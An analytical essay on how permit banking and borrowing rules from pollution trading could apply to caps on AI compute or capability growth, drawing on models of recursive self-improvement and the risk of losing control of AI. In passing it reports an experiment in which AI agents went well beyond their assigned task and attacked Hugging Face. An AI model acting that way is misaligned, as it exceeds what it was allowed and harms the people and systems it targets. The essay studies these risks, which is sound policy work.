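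Liski and Salanié find that the right response to a high pending risk depends on whether a smaller stock would reduce the damage from the catastrophe. If it would not, a higher risk is a reason to emit more, since the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and restraint gains little. If it would, as with fewer infections when hospitals are close to collapse, the best policy is to cut emissions sharply at first and let the stock rise again as time passes without a catastrophe. Tsur and Zemel, in *Pollution control in an uncertain environment*, had also found that the threat of an irreversible event can lead to more pollution, whereas the threat of a reversible one generally leads to less.

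In that second case, the government would want repayment immediately after a burst of borrowing, while the pending risk is highest, and could let emissions recover later. No repayment ratio in this section ensures that timing. A ten-year loan at 1.5 permits for one collects more permits, but only after much of the danger from the burst has already passed or caused harm.

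## What an allowance for AI development would count

A repayment ratio compares permits from two dates, which only makes sense if a permit covers the same thing at both. A tonne of sulphur dioxide is the same in 2026 as in 2036. AI development has no equivalent unit, so a regulator would first have to decide what a permit covers. A permit could cover the computing power used for training, that computing power adjusted for better algorithms, or the measured gain in what the resulting systems can do.

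### Three possible units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations chips perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is the easiest of the three units to check, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes two ways to cap it. A regulator could give each developer a budget, for instance 10²¹ FLOP a month, and count the operations through a central cloud provider or with mechanisms built into the chips. It could also limit the hardware each developer owns. A limit of 5,000 trillion operations a second would allow five of Nvidia's H100 chips or sixteen of the older A100s, and a registry of chips that report their location would help enforce it.

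Final training runs use only a small part of developers' computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final runs and the rest for experiments. An allowance that counted only final runs would leave out those experiments. Counting all research compute would include them, but inspectors would have to tell research apart from other work. Developers serve customers, improve capabilities and study safety on the same chips (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

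Operations are easy to add up, but their sum does not determine capability in the way that total carbon dioxide determines warming. A model's capability depends on the run that produced it and on the methods available at the time, so ten runs of one size do not yield a model as capable as one run ten times as large. The know-how that developers gain from research does accumulate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models the level of AI technology as the result of all past research, with a deduction for work that researchers duplicate when many work at once. Research compute is therefore closer to an emission than the compute in a final run is.

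Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, each unit of computing power counts double. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year because chips improve 1.5-fold, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold.

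To use this unit, a regulator would have to know the efficiency factor, which differs between developers and between sizes of training run. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, which the experiment did not test, the factor would exceed 20,000.

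A regulator could instead count results, such as points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. A rise of 7 points followed by a rise of 8 is a rise of 15, but gains by different developers do not add up in this way. If two developers each gain 15 points from the same starting level, the best system is 15 points better, not 30, whereas a tonne of emissions from each of two power stations puts two tonnes in the air. Developers also learn the size of a gain only after training, and they can tune a model to the tests. Cunningham and colleagues add that systems may get much better at AI research without getting much better at other work, and a broad index could miss that.

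| Unit | Adds up over time | Adds up across developers | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The operations do, but capability does not | Yes | Count chips and operations |
| Effective compute | Only with a known efficiency factor | Only with a factor for each developer | Examine each developer's algorithms and data |
| Measured capability gain | Yes | No | Test the model after training |

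Training compute is the most practical unit, but it is a less reliable measure of capability than coal is of carbon dioxide emissions. Power stations often calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn. This works because a tonne of a given coal releases the same amount of carbon dioxide every year, but the capability that developers get from a unit of compute changes several-fold within a year.

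### Know-how does not decay

Developers can copy and keep model weights, the numbers that training produces, and methods survive in papers and researchers' memories. The decay rate in the stock equation is therefore about zero, as it is for the warming from carbon dioxide, so the pollution model fits AI well on this point. Without decay, the only reason to charge interest on a permit under Leiby and Rubin's rule is the harm that an early unit does before a late one arrives.

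An addition to the stock is harder to reverse for AI, however. A developer can delete a model's weights, but the know-how remains and makes the model easier to recreate. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model five years later takes 1/243 of the original compute.

Know-how also spreads between developers. In Gan's model of two rival countries, the follower closes 10.6% of its capability gap with the leader each month by absorbing the leader's methods. Gan chose that figure to match assumed lead times and did not measure it. To the extent that methods spread, a developer that borrows permits also moves its competitors forward.

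### A banked unit buys more each year

If a developer banks one unit of compute for a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, that unit will do what three units would do today. A regulator that wants total effective compute to stay the same regardless of when developers use their permits should therefore return only a third of a permit for each one banked, and require a developer that borrows one to repay a third. Under one-for-one trading, a developer could triple the effective compute it gets from its allowance by saving it for a year.

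The rate of improvement is very uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, notes that the standard estimate of threefold a year uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage of training a language model. For models from 2023 to 2025, with the later stages included, it calculates 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. Those figures describe catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of sixfold a year. Tadepalli, who focuses mainly on the cost of running models, combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

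| Source | Improvement per year | Permits to repay after a year for each one borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, combined estimate | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 0.40 (0.66 to 0.13) |
| Standard estimate, 2012–2023 | 3× | 0.33 |
| Estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues | 6× | 0.17 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 0.10 (0.50 to 0.02) |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20× (2× to 200×) | 0.05 (0.50 to 0.005) |

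Epoch AI and MIRI give 80% intervals, and the ratios at the two ends of MIRI's interval differ by a factor of 100. Leiby and Rubin's regulator could set a reasonable ratio with only a rough idea of climate damage, but for AI the ratio depends directly on the quantity that researchers know least well.

A cap on compute might also slow the improvement. Some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from developers scaling up a few older inventions, and a cap that stopped the scaling would also stop that part. If so, the right ratio under a cap is closer to one than the ratio in the table. On the other hand, according to the same essay, capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training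 compute, probably because developers have better data.

Developers can bank computing power without banking permits. In Gan's calibration, installed compute doubles every six months even while developers pause their research, so it quadruples over a year's pause. A rule that unused permits expire would not stop this. Gan calculates that a follower that secretly resumed research during a joint pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years.

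### Research that speeds up later research

AI capability affects later research because developers use AI systems to do it, whereas carbon dioxide in the air does not make the next power station dirtier. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where systems can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field, and assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between the two. A developer that borrows permits to raise its capability by 0.1 early therefore makes its later research about 26% more productive (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26).

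The effect on speed is large. In Gan's model, going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months. By the same equations, the first tenth of the distance takes six months and the last tenth about ten days. If developers had the same compute but started a tenth of the way along, they would finish in about 15 months.

The feedback raises the repayment ratio, whereas cheaper algorithms lower it. How the two combine depends on where the improvement in algorithms comes from. If *F* is capability and research productivity is 10^*F*, each unit of research reduces 10^(−*F*) by the same amount. Choose the units so that this amount is 0.01. After *U* units of research,

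10^(−F) = 1 − U/100

Suppose developers may do 40 units of research in each of two periods. Capability reaches 0.22 after the first period and 0.70 after the second. If they borrow 20 units and do 60 and then 20, capability reaches 0.40 after the first period. Research at the start of the second period is then 50% more productive than it would have been without borrowing, but developers do half as much research in that period, and capability again ends at 0.70. Final capability in this model depends only on the total amount of research, so feedback alone justifies one-for-one repayment if the regulator cares only about the final level.

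A regulator that overlooked the feedback would choose a lower ratio. Without borrowing, research is 1.67 times as productive at the start of the second period as at the start of the first, so the regulator might require only 0.6 units back for each unit borrowed. Developers would then do 60 units of research in the first period and 28 in the second, and capability would end at 0.92 instead of 0.70.

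Now suppose that new methods from elsewhere make research three times as productive between the periods, whatever the developers under the cap do. A later unit then counts three times as much as an earlier one, and the right ratio is a third. If half of the threefold improvement, on a logarithmic scale, comes from elsewhere and half from the developers' own capability gains, the ratio is 1/√3, or 0.58. The ratio therefore depends on how much of the progress comes from the developers under the cap.

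An allowance would count compute, which produces research with diminishing returns. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. If the allowance grows fourfold a year, as installed compute does, an extra unit of compute adds half as much research a year later. A borrower would then have to repay two units for each one borrowed, before any adjustment for algorithms. Under a flat allowance, diminishing returns do not change the repayment ratio for a small loan. A permit that counted measured capability gains would need none of these corrections, since borrowing a tenth of the scale and repaying a tenth would leave capability where it would have been without the loan.

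### How strong the feedback is

Gan assumed the tenfold rise in productivity for systems that can already automate engineering work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is in 2026. They use three numbers to work out whether AI progress would keep accelerating if compute and the number of researchers stopped growing.

The first number is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so each tripling of effort has produced a tripling of efficiency. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, where a tripling adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate, those seven points have to at least triple research effort again, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point. The third is the actual increase in research productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues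 put at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points slightly less than double research effort, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last unless developers add people or chips.

The 9% figure is rough because it rests on reported gains in engineers' productivity. Technical workers in one survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, while an Anthropic document on one of its models gives a figure of about fourfold. The feedback also seems to be growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

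Tadepalli instead asks whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI systems take over more research tasks. For that to happen, systems have to become able to do more kinds of task, because otherwise the tasks left to people would limit progress. They also have to use less computing power per task, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips would have to cover ever more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each requirement, and both returns have to exceed one. The return is 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

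Both returns exceed one in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Progress accelerates in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for algorithmic improvement and in none of those in the slowest fifth. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress even if both returns are high.

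These results make it risky to fix a ratio for years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same loop and concludes that it can become self-amplifying at any level of capability, and before anyone sees progress accelerate. A regulator could set a sensible ratio from past data, and the feedback could still cross the threshold before a borrower repays.

### Research outside the cap

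Barnett studied how much algorithmic progress a cap on compute would prevent. He lists 36 pre-training innovations that developers used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models, and estimates the compute behind each from the original papers. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap on hardware at eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations to develop, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only short tests. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

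The papers describe only successful experiments, so researchers used more compute than Barnett counts. But researchers under a cap would also use compute more sparingly, so the caps might have stopped fewer innovations than the study suggests. The study leaves out the later stages of training and the unpublished methods of the largest companies. By its estimates, the compute used to develop innovations has been growing. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about a thousand H100 chips, and Barnett thinks caps at that level may slow progress.

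Half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the progress. In the comparison Epoch AI describes, most of the measured gain came from two changes, the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A cap would not have prevented the invention of the transformer, but it would have denied developers much of its benefit, which appears only in large runs.

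In a pollution programme, a source outside the cap adds to the stock, but a permit still covers one tonne. Research outside a compute cap, however, increases the effective compute that each permit allows. Suppose algorithms would improve threefold a year without a cap and about 1.7-fold a year under one, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. A flat cap on compute would then allow 16 times as much effective compute after five years as at the start. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the allowance by 42% every year, far faster than the EU now lowers its carbon cap.

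Tadepalli suggests that a government that wants to slow AI progress should limit efficiency improvements, because the efficiency return is the closer of the two returns to one. In the model, lowering that return by about 6% from the central estimate would rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, and a compute cap that blocked even a small part of algorithmic progress could do this. At the upper end of Tadepalli's interval, the return would have to fall by 60%, and a cap that blocked only half of the progress would not be enough.

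## Which kind of harm AI capability growth causes

Whether a government caps compute or limits improvements in efficiency, its rule for unused and overdrawn allowances depends on how growth in AI capability does harm. People who want to slow that growth give at least five accounts of the harm. Growth may be dangerous because it is fast, because it outpaces society's defences, because the dangerous systems it produces stay in use year after year, because each step forward brings its own risk, or because it will soon pass a level that nobody is ready for. To compare these accounts, suppose a permit covers a measured gain in capability, so it needs no correction for better algorithms.

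The best-known proposal comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower capability growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments. He does not want companies to stop training models. In a November sequel, he proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists one as "A Speed Limit to Prevent Full RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

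Lifland (2026), speaking for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to go further. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### A hazard with three parts

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 put several of these harms into one equation. Both extend Li Gan's model of capability growth, with its scale from 0 to 1. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a lab whose regulator limits both the danger and the delay. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three labs racing for a commercial prize. In both, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI is

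λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

*F* is capability and dF/dt is its growth rate. The state hazard h(F) is the monthly danger of having a system of that capability in the world. The step hazard k(F) is the danger from each further unit of capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Adding up λ over all months gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

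The distinction between state risks and step risks comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, which accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it, and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a step risk, which occurs once.

Gan took the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 18-month climb at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 40% if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treats the capped case as a 12-month pause during which safety research continues, and infers that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed. None of these numbers is estimated from data, and other forecasts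 are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

Only the step term depends on speed, and it is proportional to speed. If developers go twice as fast, the step hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so its total stays the same unless safety knowledge changes. If harm comes from speed, there must be another reason why two steps in one year are worse than one step in each of two years.

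### Growth too fast for oversight

Amodei's main reason is that the people who prevent harm need time. He points to AI systems that increasingly help build their successors, and to an experiment at OpenAI in which AI agents went well beyond their assigned task and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he makes a similar point about politics. In four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly.

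These facts show that growth is fast, but not that speed itself adds to the total danger. Suppose ten steps lie ahead and taking one step a year carries a 1% risk each year. If the yearly risk is proportional to speed, two steps a year carry 2% for five years, and the total is still 10%. If the risk rises with the square of speed, two steps a year carry 4% for five years, and the total is 20%. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, economists who study growth and catastrophe, make the same distinction. In the newer version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that faster growth raises the risk of the transition if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that it rises more than in proportion to that rate.

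Safety research gives a more concrete reason, because it accumulates with time rather than with each step in capability. With Gan's figures, a step that carries a 2% risk today would carry about 0.7% a year from now. In Gan's racing model, if safety research yielded nothing, slowing down would raise the total risk, and neither the racing labs nor an industry acting together would do it. With the fitted figure for safety research, the rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff stretches the climb from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk from 75% to 6%. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the risk falls no lower than 47%.

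Early steps then do more harm than late ones, as early smog emissions did when later ones were less harmful. Under Akao and Managi's rule for the interest on permits, a developer that borrows one step should give up 2.9 steps a year later, if the discount rate is 3% a year and the later steps are otherwise as dangerous. If the later steps are more dangerous, as in Gan's calibration, the developer should give up fewer, because giving up each one prevents more harm.

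Racing raises the ratio because the interest also has to cancel the developer's private gain from going early. In Gan's model of the race, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75% of what a lab stands to win. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and better odds of winning the market account for the rest. If labs valued reaching every milestone early at this rate, they would behave as though they discounted at about 33% a year, and the ratio would be 3.9. Gan infers the value of the prize from how fast he assumes labs race, so the inferred value is lower if the labs accept less risk. If he assumes a 25% risk at full speed, the private rate is about 7% a year and the ratio is 3.0.

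By the same arithmetic, a lab that banked a step for a year would get about three steps. That suits a regulator who worries only about safety research, but not one who worries about courts, legislatures and inspectors, since they would face three steps at once. If institutions are the bottleneck, unused permits should expire, or the regulator should limit how many a lab may use per year.

In the racing model, one lab slowing down alone does little to reduce the risk. If one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab still gains as much by going faster.

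### Capability ahead of defences

Harm may depend on how far capability is ahead of protection, not on how fast capability is currently growing. The state hazard in Gan's equation behaves much like this adaptation gap, because h(F) rises with capability and e^(−S) falls with safety knowledge. Over the 18 months at full speed, capability raises the state hazard 1,200-fold, while ordinary safety research reduces it by a factor of less than 5. Ordinary safety research would need 82 months to offset the whole increase. A lab that put all its compute into safety would still need 30 months, because returns diminish and a twentyfold increase in safety compute speeds up learning only 2.7 times.

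Protection can improve only so fast, and AI capability grows faster than that, so the gap between them behaves like a stock that does not decay.

Hospitals, banks and software companies can also defend against misuse by preparing while a capability is still expensive. A capability first appears in the most expensive systems and later becomes cheap enough for almost anyone, and some policy researchers call the interval an adaptation buffer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, and cite measured price falls of 5- to 13-fold a year. A thousandfold fall would take about five years at the slowest of these rates and less than three at the fastest. If a developer borrows permits and reaches the capability a year early, the cheap version also tends to arrive a year early. The buffer stays the same length, so borrowing reduces defenders'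 preparation time only to the extent that they could have prepared before the capability existed.

The main objection to this account is that AI also strengthens the defence. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that found and confirmed nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. They expect cheaper AI to increase spending by both attackers and defenders. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well. If better systems close the gap faster, some of the harm from going early reverses on its own. But patches help only after people install them, and lessons about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) help only after labs change how they train, so the pace may still depend on people.

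When a developer borrows matters more here than how much interest it owes. Three quarters of the full-speed danger in Gan's calibration falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, when capability covers the upper half of its range. A loan that developers take in the first year and repay before those months would add little harm, and a ratio near 1 would be enough. A loan still outstanding during those months would be very harmful. Banking is desirable if defenders use the time and developers don't spend all their saved permits at the end.

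### Years with dangerous systems

If each year with dangerous systems carries a risk, slowing down can increase the total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes that the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there, summed over all levels. Faster growth shortens the time at every level and so lowers the total. If technology stops at a dangerous level, catastrophe is eventually certain.

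The argument requires the hazard to fall towards zero at some point. If it never does, catastrophe eventually happens however fast or slow growth is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect it to fall: a richer society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. In the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, cites this work to support the view that going faster is often safer.

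How permits should be treated depends on whether a safe capability level lies ahead. Suppose the yearly hazard is 1% at level 1 and 3% at level 2. Developers start at level 1 and hold two permits, one for the end of the first year and one for the end of the second, each of which allows them to move up one level. Developers who borrow move up two levels after the first year, while those who bank do so after the second. The table shows the total hazard over three years.

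| Yearly hazard at level 3 | One step a year | Borrow one step | Bank one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 13% | 19% | 11% |
| None | 4% | 1% | 2% |

Developers reach level 3 in every case, and only the dates differ. If the hazard keeps rising, borrowing is the worst choice, and a borrowed permit should carry interest. If level 3 is safe, borrowing is the best choice because developers reach safety early and skip the year at level 2, so the regulator should want a repayment ratio below 1. Banking also does better than steady steps in the second row, since developers wait at the less dangerous level and then pass quickly through the more dangerous one.

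There is recent evidence that the hazard is rising, but none that it will fall. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models go off the rails from "very low" to "low". Gan's models assume that the danger ends when the climb does, for example because an expert-level AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted the idea of a temporary dangerous period without defending it. They expect safety spending to increase as wealth grows, but an 18-month climb would leave little time for that.

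They also give a case in which their conclusion reverses. In it, the hazard is technology multiplied by a second factor, which safety measures reduce on their own timetable, as 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. In their model, speeding up capability is safe only if safety measures speed up with it. Amodei's proposal would change the pace of capability alone, since he wants to slow it while safety work continues.

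In Gan's ceiling model, slowdowns that don't improve safety raise the chance of catastrophe. One set of limits would hold capability research to 7.7% of compute, which stretches the climb to 30 months. If safety research taught nothing, these limits would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making labs do their research with the model they had 21 months earlier would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule slows them most at the end, when the state hazard is highest.

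### A risk in every step

The danger may instead come from building each new system, because nobody yet knows its properties. Charles Jones, another growth economist, compared risky technological development to Russian roulette. Each experiment has some chance of disaster, and that chance is the same whenever the experiment is run. If developers take ten steps with a 2% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%, whether they finish in two years or twenty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, in this case, stopping development can reduce the risk by avoiding later experiments, but running the same experiments sooner leaves it unchanged.

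The attack on Hugging Face fits this account fairly well, because the agents carried it out during an experiment, not while serving customers. But it is one case, and a system that misbehaves in testing may also misbehave in use.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison with dice as "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". He writes that whether developers lose control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. Risk could still arrive in steps on this view, but its probability at each step would not be fixed. In Gan's equation, safety knowledge makes each step less dangerous, which restores a reason to delay it. The date of a step is therefore irrelevant only if nothing learned in the meantime would make the step safer.

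On those terms, one-for-one banking and borrowing do not reduce the chance of long-run survival. A regulator who discounts future catastrophes, as economists normally do, would add interest at the discount rate, for the same reason as with an unknown threshold. The total number of steps matters far more than the choice between these rules. A developer that borrows and never repays takes an extra step, which adds to the total risk.

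### A line not to cross yet

Some proposals set a level rather than a pace. Developers' safety frameworks list capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, that require stronger safeguards before a company goes further. Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, and his speed limit on recursive self-improvement also targets a level, despite its name. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit on danger, for example a 1% existential risk per company per month.

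Gan studies this last kind of ceiling and combines it with a deadline. The AI Futures Project judges that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, which could catch up in about a year if the leader stopped. Gan's regulator therefore promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of about 1.6% for each of three companies and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months.

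It can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, this takes 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety. The climb may last at most 30 months, so if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

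This helps show where Amodei and Lifland disagree. Amodei believes that a year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the lead over China allows, and would therefore require an international agreement. In Gan's model, an extra two years is enough to meet this ceiling only if research is at least 0.41 times as productive as assumed. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the minimum is 69 months, even if every chip is used for safety research. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the evidence does not yet favour either of them.

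One policy that meets both promises looks much like banking. The lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its compute quadruples during that year, so the same development work takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the lab can keep most of the rest on safety. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed figure, and at that figure it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. In permit terms, the lab uses each permit a year after its date. It cannot use them any faster, because the hazard just reaches the ceiling at the last milestone.

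The best time to pause depends on whether safety research improves with the models it studies. In Gan's basic case, a year's pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If research becomes three times as productive as capability grows, and half of early knowledge is lost along the way, the best start is month 9, which leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%. But a pause can start too late to meet the ceiling. In this second case, no pause would meet Gan's own ceiling, and if the ceiling were about three times as high, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 would meet it.

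Borrowing that stays below a known ceiling is safe if repaid one for one, as it was for the reservoir. No repayment ratio makes it safe to borrow past the ceiling, because the harm happens before repayment. Permits dated after the ceiling lifts must therefore be unusable until then. A lab that could borrow against them would also have a reason to press for lifting the ceiling early.

### What slowing costs

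Delaying AI postpones its benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some governments also fear losing the lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump answered the call to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction by adding up the satisfaction people get from consumption in every future year, discounted and multiplied by the chance that people are still alive. How much risk a planner accepts depends on θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, the planner accepts very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When θ is 1 or below, the planner accepts much more, and more still if growth is faster.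 For example, raising consumption from 10 to 100 units doubles satisfaction if θ is 1. If θ is 2, it raises satisfaction only from 0.90 to 0.99, and further growth adds too little to justify much risk of extinction.

Gan measures how much service customers lose. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the policy that keeps both promises with the smallest loss pauses for 7.5 months. Customers lose 4.1% of services over five years, including about half of those in the first two years, and the risk falls from 75% to 8%. If the full-speed risk were only 5% and the ceiling were proportionally lower, the same policy would reduce the risk by less than five points for the same loss of services. Gan does not convert risk into services, so the model does not show whether either reduction in risk is worth the lost services.

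In a permit system, these lost benefits are the cost of abatement, so they are a reason to issue more permits. Because the repayment ratio depends on how harm changes over time, the lost benefits have little effect on it unless they grow quickly enough to change how many steps are worth taking at each date.

Delay prolongs exposure to dangers that advanced AI might remove, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues for both natural and man-made risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of a natural catastrophe causing human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so the argument depends mostly on dangers such as war and engineered diseases. If AI would reduce these dangers, taking a step earlier brings that benefit sooner, which lowers the state hazard and therefore the repayment ratio, possibly below 1.

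The other objection is that the pace of capability growth may do no harm. Genewein and colleagues cite the view that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and a speed that societies can handle. On that view, taking a step early does almost no harm, so a limit on speed imposes costs with almost no benefit. If a limit exists anyway, unrestricted banking and borrowing reduce its cost.

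### Where the accounts conflict

The table shows the treatment each account implies. It splits the time-based account in two because the treatment depends on whether a safe level is within reach.

| Source of harm | Borrowing | Banking | Later steps owed for one borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Discourage, or ban if institutions are the bottleneck | Let permits expire, or limit their use in any one year | About 3 after a year, with Gan's figures |
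| Lead over defences | Allow while the lead is small | Allow, with a limit on use while the lead is wide | Near 1 at first, then much higher |
| Years at a dangerous level, hazard still rising | Charge interest | Allow | Above 1 |
| Years at a dangerous level, safety within reach | Encourage | Allow only for a later, faster crossing | Below 1 |
| Each step | Allow | Allow | 1, plus the discount rate if the regulator discounts catastrophe |
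| A level not to cross yet | Allow up to the ceiling, never beyond it | Allow, but not for use above the ceiling | 1 below the ceiling, and no ratio above it |

The sharpest conflict is between harm from speed and harm from years spent at a dangerous level when safety is within reach. Harm from speed justifies a heavy charge on borrowing, while harm from years at a dangerous level justifies a subsidy. The effect of a pause also depends on which kind of harm dominates. Gan considers a one-year pause at the start of the climb in which nobody learns anything about safety. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then passes through the dangerous levels faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. But if the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, the faster passage could raise that chance, and the saved compute would be what critics of pauses call an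 overhang.

AI progress could cause harm because it is fast or because every step carries risk. Telling these apart requires evidence on whether experiments become more dangerous when labs run more of them at once or run them sooner. A steady number of accidents per new model would support the view that the risk comes from each step. If accidents per model rose as releases sped up, that would support the speed explanation, though the models' growing capability could also cause the rise.

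A ceiling can also act as a limit on capability's lead over defences. Gan's ceiling on hazard lets capability rise as safety knowledge grows, so it limits that lead rather than the level of capability. A ceiling set at a fixed level of capability conflicts with the view that safety lies beyond the dangerous levels, because it holds the world just below the ceiling for as long as it lasts. If systems just below the ceiling are already dangerous, every year of waiting adds risk, and the ceiling is justified only if safety research removes more risk than the waiting adds.
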